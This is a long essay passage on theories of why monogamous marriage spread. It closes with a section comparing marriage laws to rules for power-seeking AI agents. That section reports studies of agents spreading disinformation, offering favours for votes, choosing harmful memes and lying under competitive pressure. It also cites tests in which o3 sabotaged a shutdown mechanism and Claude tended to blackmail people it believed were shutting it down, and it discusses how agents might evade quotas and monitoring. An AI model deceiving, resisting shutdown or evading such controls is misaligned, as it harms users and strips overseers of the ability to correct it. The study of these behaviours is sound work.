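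The judgment shouldn't count as independent support for Henrich's theory, because it relied partly on his evidence. *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, published two months later, thanks Craig Jones, one of the province's lawyers in the case, for his comments. In 2017 the court convicted the two Bountiful men whose earlier prosecution had failed. By then the community had practised polygyny for about 70 years, although it was a crime.

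### Do bans reduce polygyny?

If national laws strongly affected polygyny, its frequency would change abruptly at some borders. People on either side often share a language, a climate and a way of life, but live under different governments. Fenske therefore compared women living within 100 kilometres of each border between African countries, and allowed for gradual changes with distance from it.

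There was no significant jump at most borders. Seven had one, but Fenske discarded two because the surveys covered too few places nearby, and two more because a few unusual places produced the result. That left three large jumps, between the Central African Republic and Cameroon, Ivory Coast and Liberia, and Malawi and Tanzania. Fenske found no obvious explanation for them, and differences in schooling accounted for little.

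Ivory Coast banned polygamy in 1964, yet it remains widespread there. Fenske concludes that, with a few possible exceptions, national policies have not played a role in the decline of African polygyny. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but the test isn't specifically about bans. It compares all neighbouring countries at their borders, including pairs with similar marriage laws, and it would not detect a ban that governments enforced only far from the border.

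Polygyny has declined across most of the continent anyway. In Benin, more than 60 per cent of the surveyed women who married in 1970 were in polygynous marriages, compared with under 40 per cent of those who married in 2000. This comparison exaggerates the change, because a recently married woman's husband may take a second wife later. But Fenske found a decline in almost every country after allowing for age.

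Better child survival may explain part of the decline in polygyny. When fewer children die, a man who wants a certain number of surviving children needs fewer births, and perhaps fewer wives. Mortality among Nigerian children under five fell from more than 28 per cent in the early 1960s to about 14 per cent. Fenske estimates that a fall of this size would reduce the share of women in polygynous marriages by 4 to 10 percentage points.

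Benin banned polygyny in 2004, after much of this decline had occurred. *The (Unintended) Consequences of Changing Polygyny Legislation*, a study that Hanbo Wu presented in 2026, examines this ban and reforms in Kenya and Nigeria that legalised polygyny. It uses event studies, which track an outcome before and after a reform to see whether the outcome's trend changes.

Neither Benin's ban nor Kenya's legalisation had much effect on how common polygyny was. In Nigeria, polygynous unions increased after legalisation, particularly among rural Muslim women with little education. Laws can therefore change behaviour, but their effect varies by place. Where most people marry by custom or religion and seldom deal with the state, a ban may only change which marriages the courts recognise.

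Legal recognition of polygynous marriages can matter a great deal to the wives. Women in polygynous unions had less say in household decisions after Benin's ban, and more say after legalisation in Kenya, especially over purchases. This is possibly because a wife whose marriage is legal can claim support or property if her husband leaves or dies, which gives her more influence while they are together. Other changes at the time of the reforms could also have contributed.

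Restrictions on polygamy can harm the women they are meant to protect, as France's experience shows. In 1993 France stopped issuing visas to more than one spouse per immigrant, and applied the rule to families already in the country. The Supreme Court of British Columbia heard that co-wives had to divorce and set up separate households or face deportation, and that most families couldn't afford to separate.

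### What would an effective ban do?

Bans on polygyny often fail, so the economist Michèle Tertilt modelled what would happen if everyone obeyed one. In her model, people want children and other goods, and men stay fertile for longer than women. A man can spend his wealth on additional wives, and he receives a bride price when his daughters marry.

Under polygyny, bride prices are high, so a man profits from having many daughters. He can therefore invest in wives and daughters rather than in farms or businesses. If the law allows each man only one wife, demand for wives falls and bride prices disappear. Men then have fewer children and put their savings into productive assets, which raises output per worker.

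Tertilt adjusted the model to match highly polygynous countries, most of them in Africa, and then imposed monogamy in the model. Births fell by 40 per cent, the savings rate rose by 70 per cent and output per person rose by 170 per cent. The last column of the table applies these changes to the average highly polygynous country. The other columns show real averages that Henrich and colleagues take from Tertilt's work.

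| | Highly polygynous countries | African countries with less polygyny | Monogamous countries near the equator | Highly polygynous countries after the simulated ban |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Children per woman | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Output per person, 1985 | $975 | $1,574 | $2,798 | about $2,630 |

The simulated ban would close about nine-tenths of the gap in output between the polygynous countries and the monogamous ones. That seems too much to attribute to marriage law, since it leaves very little for disease, war, colonial rule or bad government to explain. African countries with less polygyny are also much poorer than the monogamous countries, which suggests that other causes matter a lot.

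Poverty may itself encourage polygyny. Fenske estimates that doubling a country's income per person would reduce the share of women who marry polygynously by 2 to 20 percentage points, depending on the method. The model is more useful for showing how polygyny could discourage saving than for predicting how much richer a particular country would become.

In another version, Tertilt kept polygyny legal but let women instead of men decide about having children. Births fell and saving rose, but less than under the ban. Henrich and colleagues take this as a sign that competition between societies should favour monogamy more directly than equality between the sexes. The comparison assumes that the ban works perfectly. If people would ignore a ban, a government might gain more from a practical way to strengthen women's rights.

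Tertilt's model leaves out crime, so the gains it predicts don't depend on reducing violence among unmarried men. Fenske and the study of Benin, Kenya and Nigeria examined marriages and women's circumstances, and the Utah research measured reproduction. None of them compared crime before and after a ban. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret in Utah because the federal campaign itself made polygynous husbands criminals.

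A good test needs a reform that changes the number of polygynous marriages. Benin's ban hardly changed that number, so an unchanged crime rate there would not show that polygyny is harmless. Nigeria's legalisation is more promising because polygynous unions increased afterwards. If Henrich and colleagues are right, violence should have risen most in the rural Muslim communities where polygyny grew most, but researchers would have to separate that effect from the violence of the Boko Haram insurgency.

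## Why did monogamy spread?

Monogamy spread even though no government that banned polygyny could have known whether a ban reduces crime, which nobody has measured even now. Perhaps, as Henrich and colleagues think, societies with the rule did better than those without it, even if nobody understood why. Or men who owned land may have had their own reasons to take only one wife, and the law followed their habits. The two explanations predict monogamy in different places, and only the first requires monogamy to have made men less violent.

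### An advantage to the group

Richard Alexander set out the group explanation in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). A large society depends on cooperation among unrelated men, especially in war. If a few powerful men take many of the women, the others have less reason to risk their lives for it. Alexander argued that rules that even out men's chances of having a family reduce conflict among them and help the society stay united against outside enemies.

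*Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* describes one version of the idea, in which powerful leaders impose monogamy on everyone else because they want men to cooperate. This resembles Lagerlöf's bargain between an elite and potential rebels, except that the threat comes from another society. Leaders would also have to see a connection between marriage and success in war.

In Henrich and colleagues' account, monogamy could spread without anyone foreseeing its benefits, because societies that happened to have the norm had less crime and more trade, and so gained on their rivals. They think monogamy in particular may have spread more through imitation of successful societies than through conquest.

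They find that England in the period before the industrial revolution broadly fits these expectations. But England had required monogamy for centuries by then, and so had much poorer parts of Christian Europe. Monogamy may have helped industry take off, but it can't explain why that happened in England or why it happened then.

Henrich and colleagues limit their claim to complex commercial societies and think that competition between raiding groups could spread polygyny instead. They also expect more polygyny where women or children do most of the work that feeds a family.

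These limits are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute. Conquest by a polygynous people would fit the part about raiding, and conquest by a monogamous people would fit the part about complex states. The theory can be tested only on societies that clearly belong to one class. Imperial China and the Ottoman Empire had extensive trade, skilled crafts and large armies. Both let rich men keep several wives or concubines, yet both were among the most powerful states in the world for centuries.

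Henrich and colleagues have a partial answer for the Ottomans, because they count Islamic law as a restraint on polygyny. It limits a man to four wives, requires him to treat them justly, and lets a bride stipulate that her marriage ends if he marries again. That answer doesn't apply to China. Both empires eventually fell behind monogamous Europe, but Europe differed from them in so many ways that its success is weak evidence about the effects of monogamy.

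Laura Fortunato and Marco Archetti write that social monogamy "long predates the establishment of large nation states", in a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *Monogamy, Polygyny and the Well-Tended Garden*. Fortunato's later reconstruction of Proto-Indo-European marriage also suggests this. This timing counts against the idea that large states invented monogamy, but not against the idea that competition between states later spread it or turned a common habit into a binding rule.

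### Twenty hectares and twelve heirs

Fortunato and Archetti (2010), in *Evolution of monogamous marriage by maximization of inclusive fitness*, start from the family instead of the society. They use inclusive fitness, a measure of reproductive success that counts relatives' offspring as well as a person's own, with close relatives counting for more. They ask how a man should pass on his wealth to do well by this measure, and when he does better with only one wife.

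Suppose a man owns 20 hectares. With one wife he has four heirs, who inherit five hectares each. With three wives he has 12 heirs, who inherit about 1.7 hectares each. Whether the extra wives bring him more grandchildren depends on how much a farm loses when heirs divide it.

| Grandchildren that each heir's farm can support | Total with 4 heirs | Total with 12 heirs |
|---|---:|---:|
| One per hectare | 20 | 20 |
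| One per hectare after the first, which feeds the couple | 16 | 8 |
| Twice the square root of the number of hectares | 18 | 31 |

In the first case the extra wives make no difference. In the second, a household needs a minimum amount of land before it can raise any children, so dividing the estate into 12 wastes much of it, and the man does better with one wife. In the third, small farms produce more per hectare because families work them harder, so the man does much better with several wives.

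Monogamy is advantageous only if land is scarce and estates lose more than a proportionate share of their value when divided, which Fortunato and Archetti call depletion. They think this happened in Eurasia after intensive agriculture made land scarce. Where land is plentiful, a man's younger sons can clear new fields, and a large family takes little from the estate.

Cattle also have to be divided among heirs, yet many herding peoples are polygynous. Ross and colleagues suggest a reason. Peoples who combine herding and farming are often very unequal, but the amount of divisible wealth each wife has seems to matter less for reproduction among them than among settled farmers. A small herd can also grow back, unlike a small field.

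The other part of Fortunato and Archetti's argument concerns fatherhood. A man in their model can leave his wealth to his wife's children or to his sister's. He shares half of his genes by descent with his own child and a quarter with a full sister's child, so he should favour his wife's children only if the chance that he is their father is more than 50%. His wife can offer him greater fidelity in return for a promise to invest only in her children, and both may gain. Fortunato and Archetti note that many ancient Eurasian societies had norms that made fatherhood more certain.

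The model leaves out rich men, who are at the centre of the puzzle. As Anderson and Bidner explain, all its men are alike, and so are all its women. People meet at random, and each gets either the number of spouses they wanted or none, so rich men cannot outbid poor ones for wives. The model can explain why a man with 20 hectares stops at one wife, but not why a man with 1,000 hectares does, since he could leave 20 hectares to each of 50 heirs.

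A landowner also has other ways to keep an estate whole. He can leave everything to one son, or deny an inheritance to the children of all women but one. Greek and Roman law did the second, and Scheidel stresses how closely it tied monogamy to legitimate reproduction. We would expect this of a rule about heirs, but it doesn't rule out the group explanation, since a man who had sex with foreign slaves didn't leave another citizen without a wife.

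Families can also keep some of their children from marrying by sending them to live as monks or nuns. In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) found that, among 352 societies, lifelong celibacy of this kind occurred mainly where marriage was monogamous and people inherited wealth. In some Himalayan communities, several brothers marry one wife to avoid splitting the farm, and parents send surplus sons to monasteries. In Ladakh, as many as two-thirds of single men were monks.

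This fits the inheritance theory but fits poorly with the view that monogamy succeeded by allowing more men to marry, since some monogamous societies deliberately kept men single. Monks differ from most unmarried men, though, because they live under vows and supervision. The evidence that inherited land made celibacy more likely is also weaker, with an estimated probability of 89 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent for the link between celibacy and marriage systems. Buddhist and Christian societies accounted for most of the pattern, so it may reflect the histories of two religions more than hundreds of separate family decisions.

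### Inequality without polygyny

*Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* adds the difference between rich and poor men, which Fortunato and Archetti leave out. It argues that a very unequal society can be mostly monogamous, even if no law forbids polygyny, when few men are rich enough to attract a second wife and each additional wife benefits a man less than the one before.

The model distinguishes two kinds of wealth. Rival wealth, such as land, is worth less to each heir the more heirs share it. Non-rival wealth, such as knowledge of where to hunt, can go to every child in full. A man with *n* wives has a reproductive success of

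*n*^δ × *g*^γ × ((*m* − *cn*) / *n*)^μ.

Here *g* is his non-rival wealth and *m* his rival wealth. Each marriage costs him *c*, in expenses such as bride price and courtship, so (*m* − *cn*) / *n* is the rival wealth left for each wife. The exponents γ and μ measure how strongly the two kinds of wealth affect reproduction. The exponent δ measures how much his reproductive success rises with more wives if each has as much wealth as before. When δ is 1, doubling the number of wives doubles his reproductive success. When δ is lower, the gain is smaller, perhaps because a father's time is limited or because co-wives quarrel.

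Maximising this expression gives the number of wives a man would want:

*n* = (*m* / *c*) × (1 − μ / δ).

The first term is the number of wives he could get by spending all his wealth on marrying. The second is the share of his wealth he actually spends this way. As δ falls towards μ, that share falls towards zero. He may also get fewer wives than he wants, because a woman will refuse him if she would do better as a poor man's only wife.

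A hypothetical example shows why both conditions matter. Poor men have ten cattle each, a marriage costs five cattle, and μ is 0.4. There are as many women as men, and the women accept every offer from a rich man.

| | Moderate inequality | High inequality | High inequality, lower return to wives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of men who are rich | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Cattle per rich man | 30 | 500 | 500 |
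| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| δ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Wives each rich man wants | 2 | 33 | about 5 |
| Women who share a husband | 40% | 67% | about 10% |

Rich men are ten times rarer in the second column than in the first, but polygyny increases because each of them now wants 33 wives. Women would probably refuse to join such crowded households, which would reduce the figure somewhat. Polygyny drops sharply in the last column, where additional wives bring less. Wealth there is about twice as unequal as in the first column, but only a quarter as many women share a husband.

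The study looked for both conditions in records of 11,813 men from 29 populations. Across all 29 populations, inequality and polygyny were unrelated. Among gardening peoples, and among those who combined herding with farming, more unequal populations had more polygyny, as the older bird model predicts. The settled agricultural populations varied widely in inequality, but polygyny was low in all of them. They had a smaller proportion of men rich enough for a second wife, and very rich men gained too little from additional wives to take as many as their wealth allowed.

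The second finding is harder to interpret than the first, because the low return to extra wives may be partly a result of the monogamy it is supposed to explain. Four agricultural populations supply 8,431 of the men, more than 70 per cent of the total, and most of those men lived in nineteenth-century England or the Krummhörn region of eighteenth-century Germany, where church and state already allowed only one wife at a time. The study counts successive wives as well as simultaneous ones, so an English widower who remarried had two. But he could marry the second only after losing the first, which limited how many more children he could have with her.

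The study presents its account as compatible with the group theory. Individual choices could first make monogamy common in some unequal farming societies. If monogamy also benefited the group, competition between groups could then spread it to others. A society where most marriages are already monogamous can more easily adopt a rule requiring monogamy, because few men lose by it.

### Disease, schooling and politics

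Neither the land theory nor the model of rich and poor men explains why anyone would punish a neighbour for taking a second wife, when punishing people takes effort and makes enemies. In *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy*, Bauch and McElreath (2016) propose that punishers gained protection from sexually transmitted infections.

In one simulation, small groups can't sustain sexually transmitted infections, and polygyny dominates. In larger groups the infections persist, especially among polygynists, whose overlapping relationships form networks. An infection that one wife brings into a household can reach her husband and then all his other wives. Because many of these infections reduce fertility, people who punish polygynists benefit by reducing their own exposure, and groups of monogamists who punish can outgrow groups that don't.

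Bauch and McElreath stress that their hypothesis concerns mating, not marriage. That is a serious limitation, because Rome imposed monogamous marriage but tolerated brothels, where infections spread easily. A household of one man and three faithful wives would be safer. The hypothesis predicts that polygyny should decline as groups grow because polygynists are infected more often, but hardly any data exist on infections in hunting or early farming societies.

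In *The Mystery of Monogamy* (2008), the economists Gould, Moav and Simhon explain modern monogamy through schooling. They argue that as economies develop, parents care more about how well educated their children are and less about how many they have. Rich men then value educated mothers more, and women differ more in what they can ask for in a marriage. A rich man who might once have had three wives now prefers one educated wife, so inequality among men still affects whom they marry, rather than how many wives they have.

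That agrees with von Rueden and Jaeggi's finding that high status brought men younger, healthier or more productive wives only where polygyny was absent. The schooling theory can help explain why few rich men in modern cities seem to want a second wife. It explains little about Athens or medieval Europe, where hardly any women went to school, and it doesn't explain why a society would outlaw something rich men no longer want.

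De la Croix and Mariani's political model, in which poor women come to side with poor men, does explain why monogamy would become law. It also predicts that strict monogamy comes first and that legal divorce and remarriage follow as rich men or rich women become still more common. Modern Europe roughly followed that order, but Romans could divorce easily for centuries before the Church made marriage nearly indissoluble. The model doesn't require elections, but it does require poor people's wishes to have some political influence, and it is doubtful that they did in many of the societies where the rule took hold.

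### Testing land against peace

The theories make different predictions, but their predictions often point to the same societies.

| Explanation | Where monogamy should be common | What should accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage to the group | Complex commercial states | Less violence, more cooperation |
| Inherited land | Places with scarce, privately owned land | Limits on who can inherit |
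| Few rich men and low returns | Highly unequal farming societies | Few wives even for the very rich |
| Disease | Large settled groups | More infection among polygynists |
| Schooling | Economies that reward skill | Rich men with educated wives |
| Political coalitions | Societies with many rich men | Support from poor women |

Large agrarian states usually have scarce land, great inequality, crowded settlements and an army, so a monogamous one is consistent with every explanation except perhaps the one about schooling. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to compare societies that have some of these conditions but not others, and to account for similarities due to common ancestry.

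Šaffa, Jaeggi, Zrzavý and Duda attempted this for the first two explanations in *Competition for heritable wealth, not cultural group selection, drives the evolution of monogamy* (2026). They used data on nearly 200 societies, from hunter-gatherers to ancient civilisations and historical states. According to the University of South Bohemia's *Monogamy evolved because of competition over inherited wealth, not to stabilize societies*, nobody had systematically compared the two theories using worldwide data before.

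The researchers first drew causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects under each theory. Such diagrams help researchers control for a shared cause, such as population density if it both makes land scarce and leads to wars, without also controlling for variables that would bias the results. They then fitted phylogenetic models to account for shared ancestry.

Monogamy was closely associated with private ownership of farmland and with ecological conditions that make land scarce. The evidence that it reduced violence or increased cooperation was weak and inconsistent, even in complex societies. Pavel Duda, the study's lead author, says in the University of South Bohemia's *Monogamy arose due to inheritance, not due to social stability* that both theories rest mainly on European history, although monogamy arose repeatedly outside the Indo-European world. A theory that fits several unconnected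 places is more convincing than one based on Greece and Rome.

This is the best direct evidence on whether land or social peace better explains the spread of monogamy, and it favours land. But an association doesn't justify the word "drives" in the title. Diagrams show a researcher's assumptions but can't establish that they are true. States that register private land may also regulate marriage, and both could result from effective government.

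Religion is another possible source of error, because the Church carried monogamy across language families. In the celibacy study, religion explained about twice as much of the variation in whether a society had celibates as ancestry, measured by language, did. If marriage rules spread in the same way, an analysis that controls only for language would count some copied rules as independent inventions.

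### Can old ethnographies test a claim about large states?

In Henrich and colleagues' theory, monogamy is an advantage only in very complex societies, and samples of this kind contain few of them. Suppose that 20 of 200 societies are large commercial states, half of them monogamous, and that monogamy reduces violence by a third of a standard deviation. The difference between the two groups of ten would have a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect, so a study could easily miss it even if the theory were right.

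A useful advantage could also be too small for any observer to notice. If monogamy made an economy grow 0.1 percentage points faster each year, a monogamous society would be twice as rich as an otherwise identical rival after about 700 years. An ethnographer who studied both for a year or two would see no difference.

A more basic problem is that cross-cultural studies deliberately discount shared history. That is right for finding out why monogamy arises, but the group theory is largely about societies copying one another. If fifty countries took the rule from Europe, a study that corrects well for shared history will count them nearly as a single case. Such a study can show that scarce land made monogamy likely to arise, but not why one version of it reached most of the world.

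This means ethnographic samples can't refute the group theory, but its supporters can't use them as evidence for it either. The remaining evidence is the history of a few states and the separate studies of bachelors, crime and war, which give the theory modest support at best. *New study challenges claim polygyny drives men to civil war*, an article from the London School of Economics, presents the census findings of Gaddy and colleagues as a further challenge to theories that monogamy evolved to reduce instability by ensuring that all men could marry. The findings do weaken the claim that monogamy brings stability in this way, but not the claim that it does so through the reward gradient.

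### Calming men without spreading for that reason

A landowner who takes one wife to protect his estate leaves other women free to marry poorer men. If that makes the poorer men less inclined to rob and fight, his choice reduces crime even though he didn't intend it to. The land theory of why monogamy arose and Henrich and colleagues' account of its effects could therefore both be right.

They accept that greater equality between husbands and wives, and less conflict within households, may have spread as by-products of a norm that succeeded because it reduced crime. By the same reasoning, lower crime could just as well be a by-product of a norm that succeeded because it kept farms undivided.

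If monogamy spread because of its calming effect, that effect must have helped monogamous societies outcompete others or made others want to copy them. The modern bans are weak evidence of this, because countries such as Japan adopted monogamy from Europe along with much else. Europe's power made its customs attractive to copy, and that power could have come from guns and factories alone. This process still looks like cultural group selection, since the customs of stronger societies replace those of weaker ones, but it gives no reason to think that monogamy itself was useful.

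Henrich and colleagues have good objections to explaining monogamy through individual advantage alone. If one wife were best for every man, states wouldn't have such trouble suppressing polygynous communities, and outsiders wouldn't condemn a man for having two wives. Scarce farmland also doesn't explain why billionaires in North America have one wife. These objections show that a rule has an effect beyond private choice, but not that it spread by reducing violence, because a first wife's relatives, legitimate heirs and priests could each have had their own reasons to enforce it.

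The Church's role may connect the two explanations. Henrich and colleagues suggest that its power to declare a king's heirs legitimate in the eyes of God helped monogamy survive resistance from powerful men. A king who wanted an undisputed succession then had to accept the Church's definition of a wife. If so, rulers accepted a rule that limited competition for women because it settled disputes over property and thrones.

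Researchers could test the land theory in modern Africa, where marriage patterns are still changing. Polygyny remained widespread in Ivory Coast after a 1964 ban, which the theory can explain if men there still had enough land for several wives' children. The theory also predicts that polygyny should now decline fastest where farmland becomes scarce and private, regardless of court enforcement or changes in the crime rate. Researchers would have to account for schooling and child survival, which change at the same time. They could check this prediction by comparing districts over a few decades, whereas an advantage in competition between states might take centuries to appear.

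## What does the case suggest about AI agents that seek power?

Henrich and colleagues theorize that evolution made men want wives and status, and that a marriage law restrains men without changing what they want. Some researchers want rules to restrain AI agents too, which are programs, usually built on the large language models behind chatbots, that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. One worry is power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from control beyond what a task needs.

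### Would an AI want power?

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that an AI would not want to take over the world. In their view, intelligence helps in reaching goals but doesn't supply them. People associate intelligence with dominance because both helped our ancestors reproduce, but AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. They give the example of Asian elephants, whose males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Females, who are presumably about as intelligent but have less to gain by winning, live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

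The usual reply is instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2014. Some things help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine would probably pursue them whatever its final goal was. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi can't do so if somebody turns it off, and it can calculate more digits with more computers. It could therefore seek survival and resources without having evolved any instinct for them.

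Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying takes too much time and usually fails.

Gallow also works out what a perfectly rational machine would do if chance alone determined its desires. Given any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings more resources. But it tends to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. Suppose five prizes appear, one a day, and the machine can take only one. If it is equally likely to prefer any of them, there is a four in five chance that it will let the first one pass. This tendency slightly resembles a desire for power, but it would also lead the machine to play Russian roulette if surviving each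 round brought another choice and refusing ended the game.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI might want power but not enough to destroy humanity for it, just as states seek power without wiping out all their competitors.

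Gallow's calculation is less reassuring about the agents that companies build, because those agents' goals are not random. An agent trained to make a profit has an obvious use for money and computing power, whereas acquiring them would only delay an agent sent to buy milk.

Natural selection may also affect AI in the future. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports the argument of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that competition among companies and militaries already amounts to natural selection of AI systems. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also calls it surprising that the debate about AI risk pays so little attention to evolution. If Hendrycks is right, we can infer little about what AI will become from the fact that it didn't evolve in the past.

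The history of marriage bears on whether rules that change what agents gain from power can restrain them even if their motives stay the same, though it can't settle where a desire for power comes from. Gallow's point about billionaires suggests that such rules could work, since an agent that finds power useful may still not seek it if the gains are small or the risks are high.

### What incentives do to AI agents

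El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for buyers, voters and attention on social media. Each model wrote pairs of messages about real products, candidates or news stories. Another language model simulated twenty people, who chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama on their winning messages. In one version, Qwen and Llama also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model then checked the messages they wrote about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content. These are the results for the version with comments.

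| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misleading claims about products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

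El and Zou emphasise a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Nine of the ten figures rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell after training even though the posts won more often, so competition doesn't always reward falsehood. Qwen made more misleading claims about products but won only 50.5 per cent of sales contests against its untrained version. Since El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, some of the change may have come from further training of any kind.

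The training also changed the models themselves, so the experiment resembles natural selection more than a marriage law. It supports Hendrycks's concern but can't show whether rules restrain agents whose motives stay the same.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) varied the rewards and left the models unchanged. In each round of their game, five agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among them, so an agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributed. Every five rounds, the agents elected a manager who could reward and punish the others. The researchers instructed all the agents to maximise their own earnings, and recorded how often agents privately offered favours for votes.

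| Model | Offers per 100 turns, unpaid manager | Offers per 100 turns, manager paid 5 tokens a round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six models made more private offers when the manager's job paid, and offers became less common when the job cost the manager 3 tokens a round. This is the most direct evidence that changing the rewards of power changes how hard agents compete for it. But the researchers ran each condition only about five times, and a private offer isn't always corrupt. Claude, for example, sometimes promised to reward agents who contributed, and groups of Claude agents earned the most.

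Seyedin and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the job pays, but not how much. They compared costs of 3 and 5 tokens but tried only one salary, so they can't tell whether a larger salary would have led to more deals. Claude and Qwen also traded favours for the job when it was unpaid, so removing the salary didn't end the competition.

Exclusion may matter as well. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had agents choose internet memes to post, some of them hateful or false, and awarded points for popularity. When the instructions combined a high target with the threat of elimination, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The researchers then varied the instructions one part at a time with three of the models.

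| Change in the instructions | Change in harmful choices, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Demand as many points as possible | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Add threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Double the target | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Eliminate agents that miss the target | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |

Demanding more points doesn't increase what the points buy, so none of these changes made the reward gradient steeper. The results therefore don't show that exclusion matters but the gradient doesn't. The intervals are also wide enough that demanding more points could have a sizeable effect.

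The agents also did not gamble as the theory expects desperate men to. The best harmful meme was worth only about half as many points on average as the best harmless one, because the game removed 30 per cent of harmful posts and deducted points for them. An agent far behind might still have had reason to risk one. But agents chose harmful memes from the first round, and in a tournament those in the lower half chose them about as often as those in the upper half. Perhaps the models had learned from human writing how people under threat behave, and were not weighing the odds at all.

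Scarcity and competition don't always make agents hostile. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents shared energy with each other however limited resources were, although one posted a false warning that food was sparse to keep others away. Rules about communication can also help. In the resource game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents were less likely to die out if they had to announce their next attack. They lied more often when they had permission to lie, but they also lied without it. Permission also increased deception among the bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026), but didn't help them win.

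### Rules for an economy of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that human-level AI may first appear as a network of specialised agents that trade and work together. They therefore want to regulate the market in which agents deal with each other, as well as make each agent safe. The market would operate in a sandbox, an environment with monitored links to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that an agent economy could instead arise without anyone designing it or confining it to a sandbox.

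Several of the proposals would change what an agent can gain or lose:

- Agents would put down a deposit before taking on high-risk work, and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently.
- Agents would pay for the harm they cause others, for instance by filling a shared database with repetitive text.
- An agent that took too much of the available computing power, or created new agents too fast, would face a strict quota.
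- Taxes would discourage dangerous concentrations of computing power.

The earlier formula for gambles shows how such rules could work. Suppose an agent has 10 units of computing power, could seize another 90 and would lose everything if it failed. If it cares only about computing power, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in ten. A quota limiting it to 20 units in total would raise that threshold to one in two. Without the quota, a deposit worth 30 units that it would lose on failure would raise the threshold to about three in ten.

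Owners may have reasons to undermine these rules. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider people who use agents to bargain for them and can choose the agents' goals. Each person does better with an agent that is less willing to agree, but if everybody chooses one, many good deals fall through. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger with safety checks. These take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The owners would need a common rule, as the noblemen do in Anderson and Bidner's model.

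### How far the comparison with monogamy holds

The comparison between marriage law and rules for AI is an argument by analogy, not a finding from research on AI agents. Its strength depends on whether the conditions that help marriage laws work also apply to AI.

Monogamy limits the number of spouses, which anyone can count. Money and computing power have no such natural unit, so any quota is somewhat arbitrary and needs revising as technology changes. An agent can also use one kind of power to gain another. If it has reached its limit on computing power, it could earn money and pay other agents to work for it, much as rich men with one wife kept mistresses. Society may also lose more from a quota than from monogamy. A woman who can't become a man's second wife can marry somebody else, but an agent with less computing power may get less useful work done.

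Neighbours can often tell when someone breaks a marriage law, because they know who lives with whom, although prosecutors in Utah struggled to prove secret weddings. AI agents could be easier to watch. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping a tamper-proof record of every transaction and giving each agent an identity that can be traced to its legal owner. But they admit that agents might make more decisions than people could check.

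The agents' explanations may not reveal much either. When Sakib and colleagues showed models 92 memes outside the game, the models called 81 of them harmful. Under pressure in the game, they mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes. In the game with managers, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why. When punishment was anonymous, they broke 2 to 4 per cent of their promises. Those rates are low, but they suggest that enforcement can be less effective when it is secret.

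A law also needs enforcers stronger than the people it governs. The United States took nearly three decades to make the Mormon Church give up polygyny, and Benin's ban barely changed how common the practice was. Developers can usually retrain an AI agent or turn it off, but a more capable agent might be able to stop them. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Automated systems may need the power to halt agents because they can react faster than people, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, but someone would then have to control those systems too.

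It is also unclear how well penalties work on today's agents. When Sakib and colleagues raised the chance of removal from 30 to 50 per cent, harmful choices didn't fall. Lowering the chance to 20 per cent increased harmful choices under pressure, so the agents weren't indifferent to the risk. They also report that agents chose harmful memes 63 per cent of the time just after a removal and 35 per cent otherwise. This is weak evidence that punishment fails, because the agents that post the most harmful memes also have the most posts removed.

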